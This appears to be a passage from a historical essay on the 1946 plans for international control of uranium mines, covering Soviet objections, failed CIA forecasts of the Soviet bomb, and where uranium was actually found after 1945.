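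American prospectors had to wait much longer, because the government did not release the Union Mines maps and reports until the late 1950s and early 1960s, after the peak of the uranium boom that the documents could have helped. Chenoweth dates the release of the Army's history of its ore purchases to 1961, but *A Guide to Manhattan Project* (Kesaris 1977) still marked that volume as restricted.

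## Who doubted the assumption at the time, and what answer did they get?

Few critics in 1946 disputed that rich uranium ore occurs in only a few places. Most objected instead that a government could use poor ore, that an international body could not sensibly own every mine, or that no great power would let foreign geologists search its territory. Any of these objections could defeat the plan even if rich ore was concentrated in a few places. The Americans answered the objection to ownership by loosening their wording, but they had no good answer to the objection about poor ore and made no real concession to the Soviet Union.

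### Poor ore

Before the consultants began work, American officials knew that poor ore was widespread. Wu's history for the US Congress lists five principles of American atomic policy, which she dates to October 1945. One is that rich deposits are not numerous, but that ores of lower concentration have "a wide geographical distribution". The wording comes from a 1961 summary by Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control at the State Department, so it may be clearer than anything officials wrote at the time.

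The usual reply was that poor ore was too hard to use. When Groves reported on the world survey to the Combined Policy Committee in December 1945, the members heard that developing the low-grade deposits in the Soviet Union and Argentina would take "a revolution in extraction technique", according to minutes published by the Department of State. This was reassuring only if the technique did not improve, and a few months later the consultants proposed that the Authority's own researchers try to improve it.

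Groves himself expected the uranium supply to improve. On 22 August 1946 he attended a meeting between Baruch's delegation and the American officers on the UN's Military Staff Committee. John Hancock, a banker on the delegation, asked about a quota system for raw materials, which might stop one nation from hoarding them while another ran out. According to the US Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), Groves replied that uranium and thorium were so valuable to national security that governments would be under tremendous pressure to search out every source. They would also want more efficient mining to reach low-grade deposits. He thought someone might one day recover uranium from the ocean.

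The answer was encouraging about shortages, which Hancock had asked about, but it also meant that supplies would be harder to control, because demand would bring out new ones. The notes do not show that anyone at the meeting made this connection, and the discussion moved on to the inspection of factories. Groves gave no dates. A method that took thirty years to develop would have arrived after the "decade or two" for which the consultants were planning. But if extracting uranium from seawater had become practical within that time, a country with a coast could have obtained uranium without having a deposit, and there would have been no mine for the Authority to own.

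An analyst outside the government reached a similar conclusion soon after the war, without access to Groves's figures. He expected uranium's military value to prompt intensive prospecting and the discovery of many new deposits. He also cited an opinion that the known deposits already held far more than enough material to blow up all the world's cities. If so, there could be plenty of uranium for making bombs even if it was scarce for generating electricity.

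### Whether to own the mines

The proposal to own mines reached people with experience in the mining business when Baruch chose his delegation. Acheson's committee and the consultants had declined to stay on as his advisers, partly because they wanted to be free to oppose him in public. Most of the men he appointed came from banking, according to Wu, but one was Fred Searls, a geologist who had made his career finding mines. Searls had joined the Newmont Mining Corporation in 1925 and became its president in 1947, according to the Mining Foundation of the Southwest's *Fred Searls, Jr*. He was also a director of many mining companies in the United States and abroad.

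Hancock recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Oppenheimer spoke to the delegation at Baruch's home on 5 April 1946. Oppenheimer said that the plan must not infringe national sovereignty "beyond an acceptable extent", but that happily there were no vested interests in atomic energy outside the United States. This was reasonable for enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, since no other country had built an atomic industry on the American scale, but it was wrong for ore. Belgian and Canadian producers had been dividing the uranium market between them since 1939, and Groves had warned the Combined Policy Committee of a worldwide trend towards nationalising uranium. The Authority would therefore have had to bargain with companies that already sold the ore and with governments that had recently claimed it.

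Baruch's speech in June left much more room for such bargains than the consultants' report had. *The Baruch Plan* replaced ownership or leases with "dominion" over supplies, and let the precise pattern of control depend on the geology, mining, refining and economics of each type of deposit. Baruch was stricter about the later stages of production, saying that the Authority must have complete managerial control of any plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material and must own its output. Elsewhere he wanted as little interference as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements.

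Under this wording the Authority could have bought one mine, licensed a company to run another, and only taken delivery of the uranium from a third. A mining geologist would probably have asked for this flexibility, but the speech does not show who proposed it.

Gold mines show why the Authority might have needed it. Groves had listed South Africa as the largest holder of lower-grade ore that could soon be developed. The country later produced uranium in quantity, and that uranium lies in rock that companies were already mining for gold. An authority that owned the uranium deposits would also have owned the gold. It would have had to compensate the shareholders of a large industry, then decide how deep and how fast to dig for a metal unrelated to its purpose. If it had closed a mine to keep the uranium in the ground, the country would have lost the gold too.

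The obvious alternative, leaving the gold mines with their owners and controlling only the uranium, would have let a great deal of uranium pass through private hands. Suppose a mill crushed a million tonnes of gold ore a year, containing 0.02 per cent uranium oxide. If the mill recovered only the gold, its waste for the year would hold about 170 tonnes of uranium, more than the 100-ton stock that Groves considered the minimum for an atomic project. Recovering uranium from such waste was plausible, since the Manhattan Project had already obtained some from the waste of vanadium mills. The Authority would have had to take over the waste heaps or watch them closely.

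By-product uranium also undermined the "red light", the warning the consultants expected from any unauthorised mine. A gold mine would be lawful and would look the same from the surface whether or not somebody was keeping the uranium. Inspectors would have to follow the material through the mill, the kind of work the consultants had chosen ownership to avoid.

Baruch kept the argument about warning signals, but applied it only to activities reserved for the Authority. The violations he thought a treaty should punish included possessing or separating material fit for a bomb, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running "dangerous projects" without a licence. He did not mention mining. An unlicensed uranium mine would therefore have been punishable only if the treaty classed mining as dangerous, as the consultants had done.

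Hancock still defended the plan after he left the delegation in January 1947. In *The Philosophy Of International Atomic Energy Control* (Hancock, 1947), he told mining and metallurgical engineers that the plan seemed so far to be "complete and well-rounded". He attributed the continuing objections at least partly to misunderstanding.

### Could inspectors watch the mines instead?

Some specialists thought the Authority did not need to own mines at all. On 20 July 1946 the *Evening Star*, a New Zealand newspaper (archived online in Papers Past), reported that geologists and metallurgists believed control by inspection could be effective. It named none of them and gave no details of their scheme, so the report is evidence that the view was circulating, but not of how many experts held it.

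The case for inspection was stronger at mines than at most other stages. Inspectors would have had very few working uranium or thorium mines to visit, as the newspaper noted. The consultants feared that inspectors would fall behind the scientists they inspected, but this concern applied less to mines, because an inspector who weighed and tested ore would not need to keep up with the latest reactor physics. The consultants generally disliked systematic inspection, but they had themselves made an exception for raw materials.

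The newspaper saw two difficulties. Any nation that found a new deposit could easily keep it secret, whatever it had promised, so inspectors would have to visit every country where uranium was known to exist in any quantity, or even suspected. It would also be hard to decide which deposits were too small to matter, because the few people who knew how much uranium a bomb required would not disclose the amount.

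A hidden discovery of uranium would have been as much a problem for an owner as for an inspector. A government willing to hide ore from inspectors would also hide it from the Authority, and legal title to all the world's uranium would not help anyone find it. Baruch, like the consultants, relied on continuous surveys that would also serve as a search for secret mines. But an inspectorate could carry out such surveys too, if governments gave it the same geologists and right of entry. The consultants would have replied that good geologists would prefer to work for an organisation that had mines to develop, which is plausible but difficult to prove.

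The right of entry was therefore more important than ownership for finding secret mines. Ownership was more useful at known mines, where it removed the national managers who might divert ore. Under either system, searchers would need less entry if geologists could rule out most of the world in advance.

### The UN commission's findings

The UN Atomic Energy Commission gave the technical questions to a scientific committee, which reported on 2 October 1946. The committee found no basis in the available scientific facts "for supposing that effective control is not technologically feasible". It did not claim that any particular scheme would succeed, and it did not consider whether control was politically feasible. It identified the points in the production of atomic energy where some safeguard was necessary, but did not recommend specific methods.

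The Soviet member called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because the information behind them was "limited and incomplete". He had a point about ore. Wu writes that most of the committee's information came from the United States, mainly through the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and an official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report gave no figures for ore, and Groves's estimates were still secret. Baruch himself had said that nobody could make equitable plans for producing and distributing uranium until everyone knew what was available. Under his offer, the United States would disclose more only after governments had ratified a treaty.

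Another committee then worked out safeguards for each stage of production. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's full *Report to the Security Council* (1946) has separate chapters on mines and mills, on refineries and on isotope separation plants. All three cover "declared" facilities, meaning those a government has reported. The safeguards in the chapter on mines were meant to stop uranium and thorium from being diverted from sites already on the Authority's list.

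Diversion from known mines becomes harder to prevent as their number grows. The difficulty of finding an undeclared mine depends instead on how much land might contain usable ore, and the scientific committee discussed clandestine activities in a separate chapter. Someone could therefore accept the Commission's safeguards for declared mines and still doubt that anybody could find secret ones. The Commission presented its proposals as the basic elements of a control system, not a complete plan. Ten of the twelve members approved the report in December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

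Of the countries that Groves had linked with large deposits, Canada, the United States and the Soviet Union had seats on the Commission, but Belgium, South Africa, Sweden, India and Argentina did not. According to Papers Past's *Importance of Raw Materials*, the British physicist Mark Oliphant considered the control of raw materials the most hopeful approach to the whole problem, but pointed out in September 1946 that Belgium, which had the largest supplies of uranium, was not a member. Any agreement on mines would have needed the consent of governments that had not helped to write it.

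The Commission spent much of 1947 on a second report, which set out its recommendations in more detail. It also considered and rejected twelve Soviet amendments. The two sides still disagreed about what strict international control required and whether the prohibition of atomic weapons and the system of control belonged in one treaty or several. In September 1947, ten members again voted in favour. Poland abstained, but this time the Soviet Union voted against.

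### The Soviet objection

The Soviet Union had already rejected the American proposals in July 1946, both as a whole and in their separate parts. An account held by the National Library of New Zealand describes its legal, economic and strategic objections to international ownership. The legal objection was that the plan denied the sovereignty of states, and the economic one was that the control body "could very easily paralyse the development of many countries". The strategic objection was that the Soviet Union would have to reveal the location of its heavy industry and armaments factories. Soviet representatives assumed that UN inspectors would pass this information on, giving American commanders a complete map of military targets.

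The strategic objection applied to the search for ore as well as to the inspection of factories. Prospectors need maps, aircraft and permission to travel through remote country, and a survey that never ended would have kept foreigners in the Soviet Union permanently. The concentration assumption could have reduced this intrusion if geologists had been able to use it to rule out most of Soviet territory. But Groves believed the Soviet Union had large deposits of low-grade ore, and the Authority could not have ignored those if it took his warnings about such ore seriously.

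The Soviet representatives proposed quotas instead of international ownership, to distribute raw materials fairly among countries. Hancock had raised a similar idea with Groves in August 1946, though he was thinking of hoarding and shortages. Quotas would have left the mines in national hands and avoided the problem of buying out gold companies. But they would have depended on accurate figures for each country's production, and somebody would have had to verify those figures and look for unreported mines. A government that objected to foreign geologists under international ownership would presumably have objected to them under quotas too.

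The Americans offered little in return. Baruch had presented his proposals as a basis for discussion, but at the August meeting Hancock said the delegation had no intention of compromising on its basic principles. It would accommodate other governments only on details it had not yet worked out. Oppenheimer had expected the difficulty. In April he had told Hancock that the proposed system was entirely incompatible with the Soviet system as it stood, and that the United States should make an honourable offer to find out whether Moscow was willing to cooperate. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the Commission's reports. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its resolution was not binding.

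### Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce and a former vice-president, thought the Soviet Union had a reasonable complaint about the order of steps in the American plan. He wrote to Truman on 23 July 1946 to urge a policy of building "mutual trust and confidence", in a letter that the teaching site History Matters reprints in part. He argued that Moscow held only two cards in the atomic negotiations. The United States did not know how far Soviet atomic research had progressed or how much uranium and thorium the Soviet Union had. The plan asked Moscow to show both cards at the beginning, while the United States kept its bombs until later.

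Wallace was right that the West knew little about the Soviet Union's atomic progress and uranium. In 1945 Vannevar Bush and James Conant thought the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, while Groves thought twenty more likely. British officials were just as unsure about Soviet uranium. The historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu quotes, thought the Soviet government regarded Western ignorance of its real condition as one of its greatest assets in foreign policy. A geological survey would have removed part of that asset whether or not it found much ore, because the United States would have learned either that its rival was weak or where its rival's mines were.

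Wallace's department published the letter on 18 September, when it seemed likely to leak. Papers Past's *Wallace Again*, a news report from that day, emphasises his belief that the United States had far more bargaining power than the Soviet Union and should seek an agreement even if Moscow preferred to stall until it had caught up. Truman dismissed him two days later, mainly over a speech on policy towards the Soviet Union.

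The dismissal did not settle Wallace's point about timing. Baruch had made a full account of the world's uranium and thorium one of the Authority's earliest tasks, but had left the disposal of existing bombs until the control system was working. In August 1946, a month after Wallace wrote, Admiral Richmond Turner reminded Baruch's delegation that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs. Groves told the same meeting that the transition to international control would take at least five years, even if its stages overlapped.

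## Where was the uranium found after 1945?

In 1946 the Soviet Union was as short of uranium as Western governments believed, and the United States was worried about its own supply. By the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and American officials were announcing that their shortage was over. Much of the new uranium came from districts geologists already knew, such as an old silver-mining region on the German–Czechoslovak border, the vanadium country of the Colorado Plateau and, from 1952, the gold mines of South Africa. Prospectors made most of the big discoveries in new areas during the 1950s, after the UN negotiations had failed.

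### The Soviet shortage

Russia's first mine for radioactive minerals opened in 1908 at Tiuia-Muiun, in what is now Kyrgyzstan. Its owners wanted radium, and uranium was a waste product. According to *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021), the ore contained between 0.14 and 4.52 per cent uranium oxide. Miners extracted only 5,000 tons of it between 1923 and 1936, when they struck groundwater and the mine closed. In 1925 Soviet geologists noticed a highly radioactive sample in a museum's rock collection and traced it to Taboshar, in northern Tajikistan. Taboshar remained the country's richest known source of uranium for decades, although its ore was low-grade.

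The Soviet government wanted a practical use for uranium before it would pay for prospecting, but scientists needed more uranium to look for one. At the end of 1940 they had 1.5 tons. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped their work, and Stalin did not pursue a bomb seriously until the autumn of 1942. The State Defence Committee then reopened the Taboshar mine and ran a large search in 1943 and 1944, but found no new deposits.

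In late 1944 the committee gave the mines to the NKVD, the secret police, which also ran the Soviet labour camps. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov 2000) dates the decree to December. The NKVD directorate in charge of the mines had grown out of the administration of prison camps for mining and metallurgy. Mellor writes that prisoners were forced to work in uranium mines and mills that had previously employed ordinary workers.

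The NKVD could supply labour but not rich ore. In the spring of 1945 it counted only 430 tons of available ore. Even if all of it had been as rich as the best ore from Tiuia-Muiun, it would have held about 16 tonnes of uranium, far below the 100 tons that Groves considered the minimum for an atomic project. So Groves was right that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium at the end of the war.

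### Captured stocks and Central European mines

The Soviet Union found its first large supply of uranium in the countries it had occupied. On 23 March 1945 Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the NKVD, proposed to Stalin that special teams search Germany for atomic technology and the people who had created it. Oleynikov reports that close to 40 Soviet atomic scientists went, when the country's only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. The group sent to Vienna recovered nearly 340 kilograms of uranium metal. In Germany the searchers found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide, which let Soviet scientists begin work on reactors before new mines could supply uranium.

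The Americans and British tried to leave the Soviets as little as possible, an effort the CIA scientist Henry Lowenhaupt described in *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*. They seized German scientists and materials in their own zones, and took some from the agreed French and Soviet zones before French and Soviet troops arrived. In the future Soviet zone, they bombed the Auer company's plant, which had made the uranium metal for the German atomic programme, but they could not remove the ore in the ground.

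The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that most of the Soviet Union's first uranium ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. That ore lay in the Ore Mountains, which separate the German region of Saxony from Czechoslovakia. Jáchymov, on the Czechoslovak side, had been wartime Germany's main source of ore. In Saxony, Soviet engineers reopened old silver mines and found much more uranium than expected. Tajikistan and Kazakhstan had promising deposits, but they were so isolated that building roads, housing and other infrastructure would take years. By 1948 the mines were producing enough to sustain enrichment on an industrial scale.

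The Soviet Union's most important new source of uranium was in one of the oldest mining districts in Europe, whereas Groves had expected new discoveries in unexplored parts of the world. East Germany produced more than 200,000 tonnes of uranium before 1990, over 25 times as much as the Manhattan Project had bought.

Governments used forced labour in Central Europe too. Czechoslovakia first used German prisoners of war at Jáchymov and, after the Communists took power in 1948, sent political prisoners to camps there. In Saxony the authorities conscripted workers for Wismut, a Soviet company whose name, the German word for bismuth, disguised what it mined. Groves was presumably thinking of money when he wrote of Russia disregarding costs, but Moscow and its allies were also willing to disregard harm to the miners.

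Mellor points out that the Central European mines lay on the front line of the Cold War, where an enemy could easily attack them, and that unrest in the region during the 1950s made it even riskier for the Soviet Union to depend on them. The Soviet Union therefore had good reason to keep developing deposits at home, even poor ones.

### Poor Soviet ore

The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than four years after the Combined Policy Committee heard that low-grade Soviet deposits would need "a revolution in extraction technique". The forecast was not completely wrong, because it concerned particular large deposits of low-grade ore, and the first Soviet bomb depended heavily on other sources.

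American officials had judged ore by an unhelpful standard. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005), a study by a CIA staff historian, explains that analysts defined high-grade ore as containing at least 50 per cent uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of such ore, which came mainly from the Congo. Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2 per cent, but even that was at least five times as rich as the average ore of the Colorado Plateau, which had supplied part of the Manhattan Project's uranium.

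Steury, relying partly on the historian Charles Ziegler, writes that by 1946 the Soviet Union was also mining deposits in the Ural Mountains. The ore was much poorer than that available to the United States but good enough for a bomb programme. Western analysts had no direct evidence that these deposits existed. They knew that the Soviet Union was looking for more uranium because a German scientist who had visited the country told them that a former director of the Jáchymov mines was prospecting near Tashkent.

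### The failed forecasts

The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which became part of the new Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947, had to predict when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Many of its atomic specialists were physicists and engineers who had worked in the Manhattan Project's foreign intelligence section. They had hoped to follow Soviet research through published papers, but Soviet secrecy soon made that impossible. They turned instead to things they thought they could measure from outside the country, including the supply of uranium.

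Most of the forecasts below come from Steury. The last is from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

| Date of forecast | Source | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | ORE | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | ORE | January 1950 at the earliest |
| 15 December 1947 | ORE | Probably not before 1953, and almost certainly not before 1951 |
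| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | ORE | Most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. ORE issued its last forecast three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it. More analysis had made the predictions worse. The first forecast, which its writers called educated guesswork, gave a range that began only a few months after the actual test.

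#### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The analysts had a strong clue that the Soviet Union was processing more uranium than they thought it had. In December 1946, a chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January 1947, it was shipping 30 tons a month. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year.

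Very pure calcium can be used to turn uranium compounds into metal, which reactors of the time needed as fuel. Nobody had any other use for such large amounts of it. In mid-1947 the source provided shipping papers for three railway wagons of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where German specialists were making uranium metal. Wartime aerial photographs of Bitterfeld also supported his account of what the plant could produce.

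Analysts calculated from the calcium that the Soviet Union might be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But in June 1947 ORE estimated that the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide on hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. It concluded that these reserves could not support a project as large as the calcium suggested, and that the Soviet programme was going badly. The analysts thought the Soviet Union had made only enough metal for a very small experimental reactor.

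The two estimates could both have been true for several years. The supply ORE allowed for contained about 2,600 tons of uranium, enough for nearly four years of production at 60 tons a month and 26 times the stock Groves considered the minimum. The reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb held about 150 tonnes of uranium, so that supply could have filled it many times over. It might have limited how many bombs the Soviet Union could eventually build, but it was no reason to expect the first one to be late.

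ORE's worst-case estimate was nearly right. Its analysts estimated that if Soviet progress matched the pace of the Manhattan Project from June 1947 onward, the Soviet Union could have a bomb by January 1950 at the earliest. The first Soviet test came four months before that. The date the analysts considered most probable was almost four years too late.

#### A larger reserve and the same date

CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter reported to Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that the agency had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. It had learned this from consultations with geologists, further reading and information from the field. The agency therefore raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union could build by 1955, to at most 20 if the first came in 1953 or 50 if the first came in 1950. It still considered mid-1953 the most probable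 date for the first bomb.

The British forecast was closer, although it also rested mainly on an assumed shortage of uranium. It was not fully independent of the American figures. A declassified American estimate published by the National Security Archive shows that the two countries worked out the rate of Soviet uranium mining together. If that rate was wrong, their agreement on it would have made it seem more reliable than it was.

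Uranium scarcity was only one reason for expecting the Soviet Union to take a long time to build a bomb. Groves had predicted twenty years, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that Truman thought the Soviet Union would never match the American achievement. In a 1948 magazine article, Groves argued that it did not have enough precision industry, technical skill or scientists. Some physicists predicted more accurately. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 assessment that considered other countries' incentives, scientific talent, technology and access to uranium, and estimated about 1951. But Arthur Compton, who had directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviet Union had no bomb before 1970.

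After the test, CIA officials disagreed about what had gone wrong. Willard Machle, the agency's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He meant the estimates of Soviet ore, which he said analysts had based entirely on geological reasoning from pre-war data. Steury's broader explanation is that ORE based its timetable on the American project and did not allow for what the Soviet Union had learned from spies, published American reports and German scientists, or from knowing that a bomb would work.

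Steury's account explains more of the error, since a country with plenty of ore could still have taken until 1953 to learn how to use it. But the ore estimates did particular damage. The analysts knew about the German scientists and the calcium, but discounted both because they believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium.

### Anxiety in Washington and London

While Western analysts were underestimating Soviet uranium, their own governments feared running out, and uranium was scarce for the people who had to keep atomic plants running. In March 1946, the month the consultants finished their report, officials suddenly realised that there would be a serious shortage if output from the Congo fell before the end of 1947. According to *Uranium politics of gatekeeping* (Asuelime, 2013), British negotiators threatened to leave the joint supply arrangements unless Britain received a substantial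 share of that year's oxide.

The Americans responded by trying to secure as much of the existing supply as they could. In an early 1948 agreement, Britain let them have the Congo's entire output as well as unallocated stocks held in Britain. In return, the United States accepted that Britain could produce its own bomb material and agreed to exchange limited information.

The US Atomic Energy Commission was also preparing to look for more uranium at home. According to its *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948), most of the supply so far had come from foreign deposits richer than any in the United States. The Commission expected "unpredictable demands" from defence and industry. In October 1947 it had created a division for raw materials, with an advisory committee of eight mining specialists, including Fred Searls, the geologist who had served on Baruch's delegation.

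As well as new ore, the Commission wanted better refining methods, reactors that used less uranium, and ways to recover uranium from material that its plants were putting into storage. Its researchers were also trying to make use of the very low-grade ore deposits that the wartime survey had found.

### Uranium from South African gold mines

The largest source of poor ore available to the West was in South Africa. In 1945 Jan Smuts, the prime minister, telephoned the president of the Transvaal Chamber of Mines to ask whether the country's gold mines contained uranium. According to TIME, the president replied that they did, but that the uranium had no commercial value. Smuts, who knew about the Manhattan Project, wanted to know how much there was and how to get it out.

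There turned out to be a great deal of uranium. Asuelime cites a British report of 31 August 1945 that put the combined reserves of South Africa and Sweden at more than twice the known reserves of the Congo and more than ten times those of Canada. Groves had mentioned neither South Africa nor Sweden when he ranked the Congo first in April.

The difficulty with the gold ores was their low grade. In the summer of 1949, the American diplomat R. Gordon Arneson told the Secretary of State that they held only a few ounces of uranium per ton (*Memorandum by Mr. R. Gordon Arneson to the Secretary of State*). Researchers had promising results with ores that contained more than 0.015 per cent uranium oxide. At that grade, a mill must treat about 6,700 tonnes of rock to obtain one tonne of oxide, even if it loses nothing. The ore had about one-thirteenth of the average grade on the Colorado Plateau,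 but the uranium would be a by-product of gold.

Researchers in the United States, Canada, Britain and South Africa worked on the problem at the same time, and by mid-1947 they had an effective way to extract the uranium. Making a product fit for export still required more research and a pilot plant. In June 1948 officials from the United States, Britain and South Africa discussed a contract for 10,000 tons of oxide, more than the Manhattan Project had bought from all its sources.

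The buyers were ready to pay up to $25 a pound for as much as 1,500 tons and up to $9 a pound for the rest, more than six times the average wartime price of Congo ore. Arneson expected production to begin in 1952 and reach 2,000 tons a year within a few years. He thought South Africa might become the main American source when the Congo deposits ran out.

Politics slowed the project more than chemistry did. Smuts lost the May 1948 election to Daniel Malan's National Party, which was in no hurry to sell uranium. The two sides postponed their next talks until November 1949. By then Britain had devalued the pound, which raised the sterling price of gold by 40 per cent and made gold more attractive to produce. Asuelime credits the Korean War, which began in 1950, with bringing the governments to a final agreement.

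Malan opened the first plant in 1952, at the West Rand Consolidated gold mine near Johannesburg. It extracted uranium from the waste left after the mill removed the gold. According to TIME, the whole industry cost $112 million and its owners expected it to earn $84 million a year. South Africa had taken seven years to turn uranium of "no commercial value" into a major export, well within the decade or two the consultants had planned for.

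### The American buying programme

The United States Atomic Energy Commission decided to pay private companies to find uranium, believing that "competitive private industry, under the stimulus of profits" would do this best. In February 1948 it was still working out what to offer, and warned mine operators not to commit themselves until it had published its prices. That April it guaranteed minimum prices for ten years and offered a $10,000 bonus for the discovery of a rich new deposit. In 1951 it added bonuses for the first ore from new mines.

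The Commission's outlook had changed before most of the new mines opened. On 24 December 1949 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, said that "the uncertainty of two years ago" had turned into "the assurance of adequate supplies" (Otago Daily Times, *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects*, 1949). Nearly all the uranium from the Congo and Canada still went to the United States, but Wilson said the country could keep making bombs from American ore alone if a war cut off those imports.

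Wilson attributed the change to new processes for treating the low-grade ore of the Colorado Plateau, which had been expensive to use. The first American shortage ended largely because engineers had learned to use ore they already knew about. Wilson had an interest in reassuring the public, especially three months after the news of the Soviet bomb, and he gave no tonnages. Still, he was describing an industry whose plants the government had been dismantling or selling only a few years earlier.

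TIME reported that Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had also found plenty of uranium ore in sight. The committee said that, as far as raw materials were concerned, the military could have "as many bombs as they consider to be necessary", given several years' notice and the thorough development of both foreign and domestic sources.

The major American discoveries came in the 1950s. In 1952 the geologist Charles Steen found rich ore in the Chinle Formation near Moab, Utah. Wartime surveyors had examined that formation only at Temple Mountain. In 1955 prospectors found large deposits at Ambrosia Lake, New Mexico. Union Mines had estimated the entire state's reserves at about 4 tonnes of oxide, but New Mexico became the country's leading uranium producer.

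American output rose from less than 200 tonnes of oxide in 1949 to about 16,000 tonnes in 1960. That one year's output was more than twice what Union Mines had thought the whole Colorado Plateau contained. By then the government was being offered more uranium than it needed. In 1958 it had withdrawn its promise to buy ore from newly discovered deposits, and at the end of 1970 it stopped buying altogether.

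### Canada, Australia and France

In 1953 prospectors found a uranium field in the Blind River district of Ontario that was much larger than the wartime Eldorado mine. The ore contained only about 0.1 per cent uranium oxide, half the average grade on the Colorado Plateau, but there was enough of it for companies to mine on a large scale. Canada soon produced almost as much uranium as the United States.

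French prospectors discovered rich ore at La Crouzille, in the Limousin region, in 1948. The following year a prospector found uranium at Rum Jungle in Australia's Northern Territory. Groves had not listed either country among the holders of large deposits. France had not belonged to the wartime partnership that controlled the known ore, and with its own uranium it did not have to ask the partner governments for fuel.

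Uranium production outside the communist countries first peaked in 1959, at more than 30,000 tonnes of uranium, over four times what the Manhattan Project had bought in total. Output then fell because the American and British governments cut their military purchases and nuclear power stations did not yet need enough uranium to make up the difference.

### How much uranium is there now?

The standard survey of the world's uranium is the "Red Book", published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency and based mostly on government figures. According to World Nuclear News' *Red Book confident on uranium resources to meet future growth* (2026), the newest edition lists more than 8.1 million tonnes of identified resources recoverable for less than $260 a kilogram as of 1 January 2025. That is more than 1,100 times what the Manhattan Project bought, and would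 last about 130 years at the 2024 production rate of 61,924 tonnes a year.

Those resources include deposits that are much more expensive to mine than the ore of the 1940s, even after inflation, so they are not directly comparable with what Groves considered usable. The total in the previous edition, two years earlier, was 7,934,500 tonnes, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Sufficient uranium resources exist*. It rose by about 2 per cent between the two editions, even though mines produced more than 116,000 tonnes in that time.

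The deposits are still unevenly distributed. Australia alone had 28 per cent of the identified resources costing up to $130 a kilogram in the previous edition of the Red Book, according to World Nuclear News' *Invest now to secure long-term uranium future, Red Book says*. According to the newest edition, there is enough uranium to meet even the highest forecast of demand to 2050, as long as companies invest in new mines soon enough.

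Thorium never became important in the way the consultants had feared. They were right that it could provide bomb material, and in 1955 the United States tested a device containing uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium. But uranium-233 is awkward to handle because it usually contains traces of another isotope whose decay products give off strong radiation. Weapons programmes also already had plutonium and enriched uranium. Electricity companies had little reason to develop thorium fuel while uranium was plentiful. India, which has large thorium deposits and relatively little uranium, still hopes to use thorium in reactors. Elsewhere, companies that mine monazite for its rare-earth metals often treat the thorium in it as waste.

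## Why were the estimates wrong?

The estimates of the 1940s were too low mainly because few people had looked for uranium before 1940. It sold for too little to pay for a search, and mills could not treat poor ore cheaply. Secrecy then kept geologists from comparing what they knew. A list of known deposits is only a minimum, because exploration can add to it. Assuming that uranium was concentrated in a few places required a reliable judgement about places nobody had examined, which was harder to obtain than a list of known deposits.

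### Few people had looked

Before the war, companies dug uranium ore for the radium or vanadium in it. Ore containing a tonne of uranium holds only about a third of a gram of radium, but a gram of radium sold for tens of thousands of dollars. Uranium itself went mostly into coloured glass and glazes. Chenoweth mentions a buyer in Moab, Utah, who collected rich ore for a maker of ceramic colours. The Manhattan Project bought his stockpile, which held about 24 tonnes of oxide. In the 1920s Congo ore was so rich that American radium mines could not compete, which left American companies with even less reason to search for ore.

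The government's geologists knew that the record of uranium deposits was incomplete. Butler, Killeen and colleagues wrote in *Proposed program for and present status of the Geological Survey's investigation* that data from before 1943 covered only the more obvious and high-grade deposits. They wrote the undated report while the Manhattan Project still controlled the search for uranium. Many uranium minerals occur in grains too small to recognise by sight, so a prospector without a Geiger counter or a chemical laboratory could miss them.

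Once USGS geologists had the instruments, they found more low-grade rock than they could use. In 1944 they began noting anything that contained more than 0.005 per cent uranium or thorium. They soon found billions of tons of such rock, so they raised the threshold to 0.01 per cent and expected to raise it again.

Butler and colleagues were less successful at predicting where the better ore would be. They listed sandstone and limestone among the rocks generally unfavourable for uranium, though they allowed for exceptions because the ore of the Colorado Plateau lies in sandstone. They also considered the young rocks of the Gulf and Atlantic coastal plains unpromising. Thirty years later, Lieberman (1976) reported in *United States Uranium Resources* that about 98 per cent of American production came from three districts where the ore lies in sandstone and mudstone, including the Gulf Coastal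 Plain of Texas.

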